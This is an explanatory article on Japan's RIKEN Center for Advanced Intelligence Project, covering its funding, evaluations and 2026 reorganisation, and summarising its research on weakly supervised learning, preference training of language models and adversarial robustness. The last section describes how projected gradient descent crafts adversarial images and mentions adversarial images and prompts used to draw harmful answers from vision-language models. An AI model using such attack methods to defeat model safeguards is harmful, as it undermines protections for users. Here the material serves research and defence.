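# The RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP)

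## How the centre was founded, funded and reorganised

The RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (RIKEN AIP) is a Japanese research centre for artificial intelligence in Nihonbashi, central Tokyo. Its researchers work mainly on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a person. Some prove theorems about when such learning succeeds, while others apply it to cancer, earthquakes, chemistry or robots. The centre is part of RIKEN, a national research institute whose work includes mathematics, computing and medicine, and which runs the supercomputer Fugaku in Kobe. Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) launched the centre in April 2016 and is still its main funder. The director is Masashi Sugiyama, a machine learning theorist.

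RIKEN AIP shares its initials with the "AIP project", the wider MEXT programme that funds it. The programme, whose full name is the Advanced Integrated Intelligence Platform Project, spends most of its money on research grants, which the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) awards by competition to scientists across Japan.

### Why the ministry wanted a centre

Any new state research programme likely to cost about ¥30 billion or more must pass review by the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), the government's top science policy body. CSTI reviewed the AIP project twice before substantial funding began. Both verdicts are in its *総合科学技術・イノベーション会議が実施する国家的に重要な研究開発の評価* (2016), which evaluates the project as a research programme of national importance.

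The case for the project was that Japanese research on AI, big data, networked devices and cybersecurity had fallen behind and was short of people, while Germany and the United States had large public-private programmes to bring computing into industry. In 2015 CSTI agreed that public money was justified, partly because it might prompt companies to do more research of their own. But it also found that the plan lacked detail in many places and was therefore unlikely to succeed, and told MEXT to return for a second assessment once the project had a director and a strategy.

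CSTI regarded the choice of director as the key to everything else, and wanted someone with strong powers appointed quickly. MEXT and RIKEN had settled the appointment by April 2016, though CSTI's report does not name the person or describe the selection. MEXT's *中間評価の事項* (2022), which reproduces the ministry's mid-term evaluation of the centre, adds only that the director, deputies and group heads came from universities and industry at the start of the project. Sugiyama was director by March 2017, two months after the centre opened, when he appeared with executives from NEC, Toshiba and Fujitsu to announce joint research centres with the three companies.

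### Who does what among the public institutes

The industry ministry already had an Artificial Intelligence Research Center, opened in 2015 at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), and the communications ministry had AI centres at the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT). Under the 2015 plan, MEXT would build a platform for exploiting the best scientific research, the industry ministry would put basic research to practical use, and the communications ministry would build an integrated platform for information and communications technology.

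CSTI thought the division of work among the three ministries relied too much on what each happened to be good at. In 2016 it suggested a simpler division, with MEXT responsible for basic theory and the other two for practical use. It also wanted the three ministries' centres in one place so that their researchers would talk to each other. The government's 2019 AI Strategy kept the division between theory and practical use. It assigned RIKEN AIP theory-led research on new foundations, with the aim of leading the world, and the centre began building a national network of AI institutes with AIST and NICT.

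That division has roughly held. *Science for AI／Science of AI の推進について*, a draft MEXT policy paper from June 2026, assigns AIST the job of getting AI into factories, services, medical care and security. It assigns NICT the job of building the means to develop and evaluate trustworthy AI, along with AI for cybersecurity and the security of AI itself. The roles still overlap, since AIST's entry includes AI that can explain its decisions and RIKEN AIP has a team for that too.

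A fourth institute, the National Institute of Informatics (NII), has since become important. It is also under MEXT and leads a project to build Japanese language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and to publish the models and their training data in full so that other researchers can study them.

### The first assessment, and how a model is trained

In its second review, in September 2016, CSTI praised the centre for getting set up, appointing a director and choosing concrete targets. These were helping surgeons through difficult operations by analysing video, finding decay in ageing infrastructure from the sound of a hammer tap, and predicting extreme weather. CSTI had more criticism than praise, however. It saw no overall development strategy with milestones, and it could not tell what "integrating" AI, big data, networked devices and cybersecurity meant. It wanted more full-time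 researchers on long contracts, and research into both the limits of deep learning (the use of large, many-layered neural networks) and ways to go beyond it.

CSTI observed that, for many of the chosen problems, it is hard to collect large amounts of data with known correct answers. The centre had promised methods that learn accurately from little data, and CSTI told it to turn that promise into specific research topics. A good part of the centre's later work dealt with the data problem CSTI had described.

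The hammer test shows why such data matter. An inspector taps a concrete wall, records the sound, and notes whether the concrete is intact or damaged. The recording is the input, x, and the inspector's verdict is the label, y. A model is a function f that predicts y from x using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss, ℓ(f(x), y), scores the prediction for one example, and is close to zero when the prediction is right and large when it is confidently wrong. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters a little to lower the average loss over n labelled examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). But the engineer cares about the risk, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where E is the average over all the walls the model could be used on. Nobody can compute the risk directly, because those walls haven't all been recorded. The training average is a fair substitute only if there are enough examples, they resemble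 the walls the model will be used on, and their labels are right. With few labels, or wrong ones, training can bring the average loss close to zero while the risk stays high.

### The budget

The centre started with a budget of ¥1.45 billion in fiscal year (FY) 2016, and its budget doubled the next year. Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March. The figures below are initial budgets, before supplements and carry-overs. The early figures come from the mid-term evaluation, and those for FY2019 to FY2024 come from the ministry's yearly review sheets, MEXT's *令和4年度行政事業レビューシート* (2022) and *令和5年度行政事業レビューシート* (2023). The last two come from MEXT's *令和８年度当初予算案・令和７年度補正予算（情報科学技術関連）について* (2026), a summary of spending on information science.

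| Fiscal year | RIKEN AIP, initial budget (¥ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.45 |
| 2017 | 2.95 |
| 2018 and 2019 | 3.05 a year |
| 2020 to 2023 | 3.25 a year |
| 2024 | 3.25 (the ministry's request) |
| 2025 | 2.8 |
| 2026 | 2.7 |

The budget stayed flat although MEXT sought an increase. For FY2023 it requested ¥3.8 billion and received ¥3.25 billion, the same as before. Spending varied more than the budget, from ¥2.94 billion in FY2020 to ¥3.61 billion in FY2022, partly because the global chip shortage delayed the installation of new equipment and the centre carried ¥414 million over from FY2021 to FY2022. Of the ¥3.61 billion, ¥1.76 billion went to staff, ¥1.41 billion to rent, services and outsourced software, and ¥0.45 billion to equipment.

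Between FY2023 and FY2026 the budget fell by about 17 per cent, though the comparison is approximate because the basis of the figures changed. The review sheets cover a subsidy for the centre alone, while the ¥2.8 billion and ¥2.7 billion figures include the ministry's estimate of the centre's share of RIKEN's block grant, which is the state's general operating funding for the whole institute.

The budget of the AIP project as a whole, by contrast, rose from ¥11.2 billion in FY2025 to ¥12.2 billion in FY2026. JST's grants account for ¥9.4 billion of the FY2026 total, up from ¥8.4 billion. The JST figures are estimates, because the money is part of JST's block grant. The project's ¥12.2 billion is more than four times the budget of RIKEN AIP itself. The two parts of the project share people, such as Naonori Ueda, a deputy director of the centre who also supervises one of the JST grant programmes.

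Other AI programmes under the same ministry receive more money. NII's work on transparent and reliable language models has ¥0.8 billion in the FY2026 budget and received another ¥4.7 billion from the FY2025 supplementary budget, mainly for computing power. Together that is twice what RIKEN AIP gets. "AI for Science", the ministry's drive to speed up research in every field with AI, received far more than either, with ¥37 billion from the same supplementary budget and another ¥7.6 billion for shared computers.

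These figures are not directly comparable, because supplementary money is a one-off and the AI for Science programme runs until FY2028. MEXT's policy outline *今後の情報科学技術分野の取組方針について* (July 2026) splits the ¥37 billion into ¥32 billion for large projects and ¥5 billion for about a thousand small grants. The large projects must pair an AI researcher with a scientist from another field, so some of this money may well reach people at RIKEN AIP. Still, new money has fairly clearly gone to language models and to AI as a tool for other sciences, while the budget of the centre that the government had chosen for basic theory has shrunk.

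### What the evaluators made of it

In its first decade the centre had three groups. The Generic Technology group worked on learning algorithms, optimisation and theory. The Goal-Oriented Technology group applied this work to fields such as medicine, materials and disaster prevention. A third group studied AI in society until it closed in March 2026.

In a mid-term evaluation finished in July 2020, MEXT's committee rated the centre highly on need, effectiveness and efficiency, and recommended that it continue. The committee was impressed by how fast Sugiyama had assembled people. By January 2020 the centre had 53 heads of research teams and 110 full-time researchers, and 34 part-time team leaders linked it to universities around the country. The results the committee singled out included algorithms for deep learning from incomplete data, a method for finding the features of cancer in tissue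 images that no doctor had labelled, and a fast estimator of earthquake shaking trained on a small number of supercomputer simulations.

The same MEXT committee repeatedly asked for a clearer vision. It wanted more joint work between the groups and a new strategy, "as soon as possible", for starting a research trend that the rest of the world would follow. It also warned that paper counts, one of its own measures, were a poor way to judge a fast-moving field. Six of its 22 members, including a deputy director of the centre, had conflicts of interest and properly stayed out of the deliberations. Such conflicts were probably hard to avoid because Japan's AI research community is small.

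Outside reviewers who read the ministry's review sheet in 2022 were less enthusiastic. They accepted that the project mattered, but after more than five years they expected to see the research in use, and they found some results but not enough. MEXT had also given them too little information to judge the project's effect on society. The ministry's own review team agreed that this was partly a complaint about paperwork, but it also told the project to improve how it measured its effect.

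The centre's target for FY2020 and FY2021 was 1,100 papers and conference talks a year, but it produced 459 and 382. MEXT attributed the shortfall to conferences cancelled because of the pandemic. For FY2022 the target was lowered to 500, and the centre produced 697. The ministry records this as 139 per cent of target, but it would have been 63 per cent of the earlier one. The centre's record on practical use looks better, with five pieces of its research having reached field trials by the end of FY2022, one more than planned.

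CSTI also returned to the project in 2022, this time to check the ministry's evaluation rather than the centre's science. Its March draft, *総合科学技術・イノベーション会議が実施する国家的に重要な研究開発の評価* (2022), found the committee, method and criteria sound, and noted that MEXT had acted on the earlier criticisms. CSTI's one reservation was that it could not quite tell whether the ministry had judged the centre objectively against each criterion. The reservation was mildly worded, but it fits with the trouble the outside reviewers had. By 2022 there was a good deal of evidence that the centre did respected research, but rather little, at least in the official record, about the results of that research.

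### The new structure of April 2026

The AIP project had a ten-year plan that ran out at the end of FY2025, so somebody had to decide whether the centre would survive it. MEXT's advisory committee on information science did so two years ahead, in a paper of 22 March 2024. According to the summary that MEXT gives, the committee argued that AI had changed a great deal since 2016 but that research on the technology itself was still necessary, all the more so now that ordinary people were using it. The centre should therefore continue from FY2026, with three lines of research:

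- deeper mathematical study of machine learning;
- general-purpose AI that works in real environments;
- advanced AI for solving social problems and speeding up science.

The committee wanted the work to include safety and other social questions, but did not make them a fourth line. It also wanted the centre to coordinate AI research across RIKEN and bring in students before they reach a doctorate.

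The new structure follows the list almost item by item. RIKEN AIP's April 2026 brochure sets out all the groups and their teams.

| Group | Head | Teams and units | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Intelligence | Masashi Sugiyama | 17 | Principles of machine learning, with the aim of making AI more reliable, interpretable and safe |
| Domain Intelligence | Naonori Ueda | 14 | AI that builds in the theories and laws of a particular science |
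| Physical Intelligence | Tatsuya Harada | 7 | AI that perceives and acts in the real world, including robots |

The Mathematical group has teams for learning from imperfect information (led by Sugiyama), deep learning theory, causal inference and measuring uncertainty, as well as a small AI Safety and Reliability Unit. The Domain group's subjects range from molecules and genetics to astrophysics, music and natural disasters. The "physical" group covers robot learning and three-dimensional vision, but it also includes the security and privacy team and the explainable AI team, which have little to do with bodies or robots. Work on reliable AI is therefore spread across the centre, and the group names give little indication of where it is done.

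The reorganisation reduced the number of teams and units from 46 to 38. In December 2025, before the change, MEXT counted 683 people at the centre, plus 35 support staff. The full-time equivalent is probably lower, because RIKEN AIP has always relied on team leaders who hold university posts, and in FY2018 it took in 215 students as part-time researchers and 147 people from companies.

### A "Science of AI"

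The ministry is again discussing what it wants from such research. The June 2026 draft, written for a committee on AI for Science, distinguishes three things that Japanese policy had tended to treat as one. AI for Science is the use of AI to do research. Science for AI uses ideas from mathematics, physics, brain science and other fields to build better AI. Science of AI studies AI systems themselves, including their abilities, limits and the behaviours that appear unexpectedly as they grow, so that people can evaluate, predict and control them. MEXT concedes that the last two overlap and that none of the definitions has international standing.

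The draft lists thirteen possible research directions. Seven are mostly about building AI: new architectures, better reasoning, more efficient use of data, lower energy use, AI that draws on scientific laws, systems that handle several kinds of input and act as agents, and AI combined with machines in the real world. The other six are closer to the Science of AI as the draft defines it: the inner workings of models, how abilities emerge with scale, how to measure those abilities, predictability and control, interaction with people, and "safety, reliability and alignment", where alignment means getting a system to pursue what people intend. The numbering does not imply a ranking, and the draft commits no money to any of the directions, including safety research.

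RIKEN AIP appears in an annex as one of eight examples of existing work at universities and public institutes. Its entry lists the aims of the three new groups. Reliability, interpretability and safety come under the first group, as qualities that a mathematical understanding of machine learning should improve. The ministry describes NII's language model centre as combining Science for AI with Science of AI. It does not describe RIKEN AIP this way, although the work listed in AIP's entry seems to fit both categories.

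In the same draft, MEXT says that the centre will keep its "core role" in Japanese AI research under the new structure. MEXT also considers what the state should do now that private companies lead AI development, and provisionally proposes basic research, training, shared infrastructure, and safety and reliability. Two weeks later the cabinet adopted its Integrated Innovation Strategy for 2026, which sets priorities for MEXT and the communications ministry. These include theoretical research and new algorithms based on the mathematical sciences, and work to make foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most current AI products, more transparent and reliable.

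## Learning theory: missing labels, wrong labels and human preferences

Weakly supervised learning, or training with labels that are missing, partial or wrong, is one response to the shortage of labelled data that CSTI pointed out in 2016. Sugiyama's group at RIKEN AIP, the Imperfect Information Learning Team, works on it. Taiji Suzuki's Deep Learning Theory Team studies the related question of how accurately deep networks can learn from a given amount of data.

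Their methods make up for the missing information with an assumption, often about a single number, such as the share of a city's walls that are damaged or the share of labels that are wrong. How well the methods work depends largely on how accurate that assumption is.

### Learning without negative examples

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a two-class classifier from some labelled positives and a large unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives, with no labelled negatives. For example, a city inspector might have hammer recordings from a thousand walls that turned out to be damaged and many thousands more recordings that nobody has checked, but none labelled "intact". Search and outlier detection often produce data of this kind.

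Treating every unchecked wall as intact would be easy, but some of those walls are damaged, so the classifier would learn from wrong labels. Marthinus du Plessis, Gang Niu and Sugiyama showed in 2014, before the centre existed, how to subtract the error. Let π be the share of positives among all walls, and take four average losses:

- *a* is the loss on positives;
- *b* is the loss on the same positives when treated as negatives;
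- *u* is the loss on unlabelled examples, all treated as negatives;
- *n* is the loss on true negatives, which nobody can measure directly.

The risk is πa + (1 − π)n. The unlabelled data are a mixture of positives and negatives in the same proportions, so u = πb + (1 − π)n. Rearranging gives the negatives' part of the risk, (1 − π)n = u − πb, and the whole risk becomes

risk = πa + (u − πb).

Positive and unlabelled data are now enough to estimate every term on the right, provided π is known. The estimate is also unbiased, meaning that for a fixed classifier it is correct on average over many samples.

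The estimate goes wrong with deep networks. If π = 0.4, a = 0.1, u = 0.30 and b = 0.9, it is 0.04 + (0.30 − 0.36) = −0.02, but the true risk cannot be negative because losses never are. This happens because a flexible network can memorise the labelled positives so closely that treating them as negatives gives a very high loss, while it classes most of the *unlabelled* positives as negative. The formula then subtracts more loss than those unlabelled positives contributed. Training makes this worse because it minimises the estimate, which has no lower bound with some loss functions.

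*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) replaces the bracket with zero whenever it is negative, so the estimate in the example becomes 0.04 + 0 = 0.04. Their training program works through the data in small batches. When a batch makes the bracket negative, the program also adjusts the network to raise it, which undoes some of the memorisation.

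The correction can only raise the estimate, so on average the estimate is now a little too high. Kiryo and colleagues proved that for a fixed classifier this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow, as long as the true loss on negatives is above zero. They also proved that the estimate's error shrinks at the best possible rate, in proportion to π/√(number of positives) + 1/√(number of unlabelled examples). Their guarantee for a *trained* classifier includes another term that depends on how flexible the model is. This term shrinks with more data for simple linear models, but not for a model flexible enough to fit anything. The evidence for using the method with deep networks therefore comes mostly from experiments.

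The experiments used four datasets of handwritten digits, newsgroup posts, small photographs and standard numerical data. Each positive-unlabelled (PU) method got 1,000 labelled positives and the whole training set as unlabelled data. Ordinary supervised training got the same number of positives and between about 250 and 560 labelled negatives. The older unbiased PU method overfitted badly on all four datasets, and the new one did not. The new method also beat ordinary training on three datasets and roughly matched it on the newsgroup posts, although it had no labelled negatives.

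In practice somebody has to estimate π. Kiryo and colleagues tested estimates between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true value. On the digits, any error hurt, and guessing too low hurt more than guessing too high. The best guess was 1.2 times the true value on the photographs and 1.1 times on the other two datasets. In the worked example, guessing that π is 0.32 instead of 0.4 makes the bracket 0.30 − 0.288, which is just above zero, so the correction never starts and the memorisation continues. A guess that is too high starts the correction early, which makes the risk estimate less accurate but often gives a better classifier.

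Researchers still build on this work. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) says that the method and its unbiased predecessors "revolutionized the field", and develops another non-negative estimator for data in which one class is much rarer than the other. But according to *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020), minimising these estimates penalises mistakes on negative examples too little.

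### Two networks that check each other's data

Deep networks have enough parameters to memorise wrong labels, even random ones, but they tend to learn the correctly labelled examples first. An example with a low loss early in training therefore probably has a correct label. A program could keep only the low-loss examples, but if a single network selects its own training data, its early mistakes feed back into later selections.

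*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks with the same design but different random starting points. In each batch of 128 examples, each network selects the ones on which its loss is lowest, and the *other* network trains on them. Because the networks start differently, they make somewhat different mistakes, and each can filter out some of the other's.

The share of each batch kept in training round T is R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1), where τ is the share of labels believed to be wrong. With 45 per cent wrong labels, the program keeps nearly everything at first, 77.5 per cent in round 5, and 55 per cent from round 10 until training ends at round 200. It drops little at the start because the networks aren't yet good enough to identify wrong labels and haven't begun to memorise them.

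Han and colleagues corrupted the training labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They left the test labels clean. "Spread" noise replaces a label with any other class at random. "Paired" noise always replaces it with one particular class, to imitate people who confuse similar things. Paired noise is harder to handle because, when 45 per cent of labels are corrupted, the right label is only ten percentage points more common than the wrong one.

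| Images and noise | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20% spread | 94.1 | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| MNIST, 50% spread | 66.1 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
| MNIST, 45% paired | 56.5 | 87.6 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% spread | 76.3 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% spread | 48.9 | 74.0 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% paired | 49.5 | 72.6 | 58.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% spread | 47.6 | 54.2 | 61.9 |
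| CIFAR-100, 50% spread | 25.2 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 45% paired | 32.0 | 34.8 | 32.1 |

The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, averaged over the last ten rounds. Co-teaching beats ordinary training in every case, and by a wide margin on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the noise is heavy. A competing method, which estimates how often each class is mislabelled as each other class, does better on all three collections with 20 per cent noise. No method works well on CIFAR-100 with paired noise.

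The method more or less assumes that examples with a low loss are correctly labelled, so it can throw away correctly labelled examples that are merely unusual, such as a rare kind of concrete damage. It can also keep wrong labels if both networks have memorised them or if the errors follow a pattern that both have learned. Swapping examples helps only as long as the two networks make different mistakes.

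The program also needs a setting for how many examples to drop. In the main experiments Han and colleagues gave it the true noise rate, and they suggested estimating the rate from validation data when it is unknown. On MNIST with 45 per cent paired noise, accuracy was 67 per cent when the program dropped examples at half the true noise rate, 88 per cent at the true rate, 98 per cent at 1.25 times the true rate and 69 per cent at 1.5 times. Dropping somewhat more examples than the true rate therefore helped, but accuracy fell sharply when the program dropped slightly more than that. Han and colleagues left a theoretical guarantee to future work.

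### Training a language model on preferences

Language model developers also face a labelling problem. After a model has learned from a large body of text, they collect judgements about which of its answers are better and train it to produce more like those. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to score answers, then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judgements.

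Both usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. In this model, every answer has a hidden score, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. But preferences can be circular. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. The formula requires the same score difference for each pair, but the three differences must add up to zero, so each is zero and the model predicts 50 per cent for every comparison. No set of scores fits these preferences, so more data won't help.

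Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, used this counterexample to argue for a method with no formula for preference. Their data are unpaired answers marked "preferred" or "rejected". They assume that preferred answers come from one probability distribution, p₊, and rejected answers from another, p₋, and train the language model to imitate p₊.

The method works through a density ratio, which is how much likelier an example is under one distribution than under another. Say a particular answer makes up 2 per cent of preferred answers to some question and 6 per cent of rejected ones. The ratio p₋/p₊ is 3. If people mark half of the original model's answers as preferred, that model must produce this answer 4 per cent of the time. More generally, with *t* as the share marked preferred, the original model's distribution is p_ref = t·p₊ + (1 − t)·p₋. The ratio implied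 by the model in training, p_θ, is then

g = (1/(1 − t)) · p_ref/p_θ − t/(1 − t).

Before training, p_θ equals p_ref and the implied ratio is 1, as if the answer were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. If training lowers the answer's probability from 4 to 2 per cent, the implied ratio becomes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, which is correct. The model then gives the answer exactly as often as it occurs among preferred answers. Higuchi and Suzuki find the right ratio using the same loss as an ordinary classifier that sorts answers into preferred and rejected.

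This comes directly from older work by Sugiyama and Suzuki. A density ratio can be calculated by estimating two distributions and dividing one by the other, but small errors in the denominator can become huge errors in the ratio. From 2007 Sugiyama and colleagues developed ways to estimate the ratio directly, at first for cases where the training data don't resemble the data a model will be used on. If one kind of wall is three times as common in the city as in the training set, its examples should count three times as much in training. In 2012 Sugiyama, Suzuki and Takafumi Kanamori put many of these methods into one mathematical framework, which Higuchi and Suzuki apply to language models.

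Their main theorem establishes statistical consistency, meaning that the trained model approaches p₊ as the data grows, whatever form people's preferences take. The squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers in the smaller set. If the model isn't flexible enough to represent p₊, some error remains however much data there is.

That is an advantage over methods based on Bradley–Terry, but p₊ is only the distribution of answers that annotators marked as preferred, so if they like confident falsehoods, a consistent method will learn confident falsehoods. The proof also assumes that *t* is the same for every question, although people surely approve of more answers to easy questions than to hard ones. The error bound is divided by the square of the probability of the least likely preferred answer. For an answer several hundred words long, that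 probability is extremely small, so the bound is too loose to be useful with any realistic amount of data.

In early tests the training became unstable, with sudden spikes in the size of the updates. Higuchi and Suzuki stopped the spikes by passing each example's loss through a smoothing function. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, pointed out that the consistency guarantee doesn't hold for the smoothed loss.

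The experiments used four fairly old models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. On unpaired data, Higuchi and Suzuki compared the new method with KTO and BCO, which also need no pairs, on five tests. The new method scored highest in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and test, including all four for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. KTO scored highest with all four models on AlpacaEval, the test that measures preference most directly, in which another AI model judges which answers are better. KTO led there by 13 to 16 percentage points, though Higuchi and Suzuki describe the lead as slight.

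The method did better against DPO. Higuchi and Suzuki split a paired dataset into single answers, which discards information that DPO could use, but their method still won 13 of 20 comparisons and tied one. It led by 4 to 8 points on AlpacaEval. Many of the other differences are well under a point, and the three smaller models scored about 25 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, which is no better than guessing. The paired data also came from ratings by the AI model GPT-4, so neither method was learning from people.

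Takahashi and colleagues, who work at the telecoms company NTT and its mobile business, traced the instability to the ratio p₋/p₊, which has no upper limit if some kind of answer appears among the rejected ones but almost never among the preferred ones. They instead use the ratio of p₊ to the mixture αp₊ + (1 − α)p₋, which can never exceed 1/α, or 2 if α is one half. The idea comes from a 2013 paper by Makoto Yamada, Suzuki and others. Their method restores the guarantee without the extra smoothing, although it still relies on the assumption of a fixed share for every question.

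The original method did better against KTO in their tests with newer models. On the same unpaired dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 9.3 per cent of the time after training with KTO, 15.7 per cent with Higuchi and Suzuki's method and 17.3 per cent with the new one. KTO had been well ahead in the earlier tests, so the ranking evidently depends a lot on the model and the judge. On a second dataset, the two density ratio methods were about equal. DPO, which had paired labels there, did clearly better than both on the two smallest models, scoring 12.4 per cent on one of them against 8.8 for the new method.

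### When the human feedback is wrong

None of this helps if people label the wrong answer as better. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, put the usual share of wrong labels in preference data at 20 to 40 per cent, but estimates for single datasets vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), error-finding software flagged 39 per cent of Anthropic's HH, a widely used collection of human choices, but under 4 per cent of another collection, HelpSteer. A flag marks only a possible error, and when two answers are about equally good, there may be no correct label.

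Sugiyama's team has tested its older ideas on this problem. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each comparison as a two-class problem, in which the first answer is either better or worse than the second. It uses a symmetric loss, which means that the losses under the two opposite labels always add up to the same total. The sigmoid loss that Kiryo and colleagues used for PU learning is symmetric.

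This helps because the better model still has the lower measured risk as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. If the loss is scaled so that the total is 1, and a share ε of the labels is flipped, a model with true risk R has risk 1 − R on the flipped labels. Its measured risk is therefore (1 − ε)R + ε(1 − R) = (1 − 2ε)R + ε. With 30 per cent flipped, true risks of 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.34 and 0.38. Unlike Co-teaching, the method drops no examples and does not require the noise rate. Nishimori and colleagues also proved that label errors that are mostly in one direction can be reduced to this case, because the order of the two answers is arbitrary and swapping them swaps the label.

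They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 comparisons, flipped some of the labels at random, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the model's answers against reference answers. The table gives the percentage of wins on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings. Robust DPO is a variant of DPO that corrects for a known noise rate, and they gave it the true rate. ROPO is another noise-resistant method, but they used only its loss function.

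| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO's loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| 30% | 57.0 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 62.8 |
| 40% | 55.5 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 60.7 |

On Anthropic's human data the gains were smaller. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss scored 82.1 per cent against DPO's 79.6. ROPO's loss did not differ significantly from the sigmoid loss on this data. The sigmoid loss beat DPO even when no labels were flipped, perhaps because both datasets already contain errors. A symmetric loss is robust to wrong labels but recovers only the order of the answers, not how much better one is than another. The proof that training improves the model also assumes unlimited data.

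Masahiro Fujisawa, who works partly at RIKEN AIP, took an approach closer to Co-teaching. In ordinary DPO, the pairs that the model most confidently ranks opposite to their labels have the most influence on training, and those are often the mislabelled ones. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) multiply each pair's influence by the probability that the model gives to its label, raised to a power γ. With γ = 1, a label with a probability of 1 per cent keeps a hundredth of its influence. The method therefore reduces the influence of suspicious examples gradually, whereas Co-teaching drops them. It also estimates the share of wrong labels from the noisy data. They applied the method to Anthropic's data, where it flagged a substantial number of labels, and removing those improved the results of several training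 methods.

The estimate assumes that a good model would give almost no probability to a flipped label. That is reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but when two answers are nearly equal, a good model would find the flipped label about as likely as the right one. People also make more mistakes when the answers are close, whereas the proof by Nishimori and colleagues assumes that errors are equally likely on easy and hard comparisons. They name this assumption as the main thing to fix, and a year later *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* still described learning from errors that vary with difficulty as an open problem.

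## Robustness, evaluation and the safety of language models

Researchers at RIKEN AIP have worked on three problems in this area. A model trained on correct labels can still fail when somebody tampers with its input, a language model can give an accurate answer that helps a criminal, and a high test score means little if the model saw the answers during training. The work on harmful answers has since moved to the National Institute of Informatics (NII).

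### Training on altered images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. With images, researchers usually limit how much each colour value can change to a small amount, ε. If ε is 8/255, each value on the usual 0 to 255 scale can change by at most 8, so the picture looks much the same to a person.

The attacker can calculate which changes to make. In projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method, a program works out how the loss responds to each colour value and moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It brings any value that has passed the limit back within it, then repeats these steps, often 10 or 20 times.

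The usual defence, adversarial training, makes this attack part of training. For each image xᵢ, the program searches for the altered version x̃ᵢ with the highest loss, then adjusts the model to lower that loss. The model f therefore minimises the average of the worst cases:

(1/n) Σ max ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), yᵢ),

where the maximum is over all images within ε of xᵢ. The drawback is that the model often becomes less accurate on images that nobody has altered.

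*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) attributed part of this loss to the search for the worst case. After ten steps, the model may treat an altered image of a cat like one of a typical dog. Training it to label that image a cat while still recognising real dogs mixes the two classes in the network's inner layers. Sugiyama and Gang Niu were among the paper's authors, and Jingfeng Zhang did the preliminary work as an intern at RIKEN AIP.

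Their method, friendly adversarial training (FAT), uses the altered image with the lowest loss among those that the model misclassifies by a set margin. In practice, it stops PGD early. If the model first mistakes the cat for a dog at step 4, ordinary adversarial training continues to step 10, but FAT stops at step 4, or a step or two later if the user wants a tougher example. If ten steps don't fool the model, FAT uses the tenth image, as ordinary training does. Training gets harder as the model improves, because a better model takes more steps to fool. Stopping early also saves computing time.

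Zhang and colleagues tested FAT on CIFAR-10, a photograph collection also used to test Co-teaching. They also combined it with TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training that uses both clean and altered images. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, and the attack is PGD with 20 steps.

| Training method | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 |
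| FAT, ε = 8/255 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| FAT, ε = 16/255 | 87.0 | 49.9 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.6 |
| FAT with TRADES, ε = 8/255 | 86.6 | 56.0 |
| FAT with TRADES, ε = 16/255 | 84.4 | 57.1 |

The top three rows and the bottom three used slightly different networks and test procedures, so rows are comparable only within each set. FAT gained either two points on clean images or four on attacked ones over ordinary adversarial training, depending on ε. With TRADES the gains were smaller, and each came with a small loss in the other column.

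The results show that FAT loses less accuracy than its rivals. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a model can be robust without losing ordinary accuracy is too strong, because the table has no model without adversarial training to compare against. Even the best model got 43 per cent of the attacked images wrong. FAT is also an empirical defence, meaning its robustness is measured against known attacks, with no proof that new ones will fail.

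FAT is now six years old, and attacks of this kind have spread well beyond image classifiers. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial images and prompts as a common way to test models that take both pictures and text. Attackers of these models usually want a harmful answer instead of a wrong label, so a defence also needs a definition of harm.

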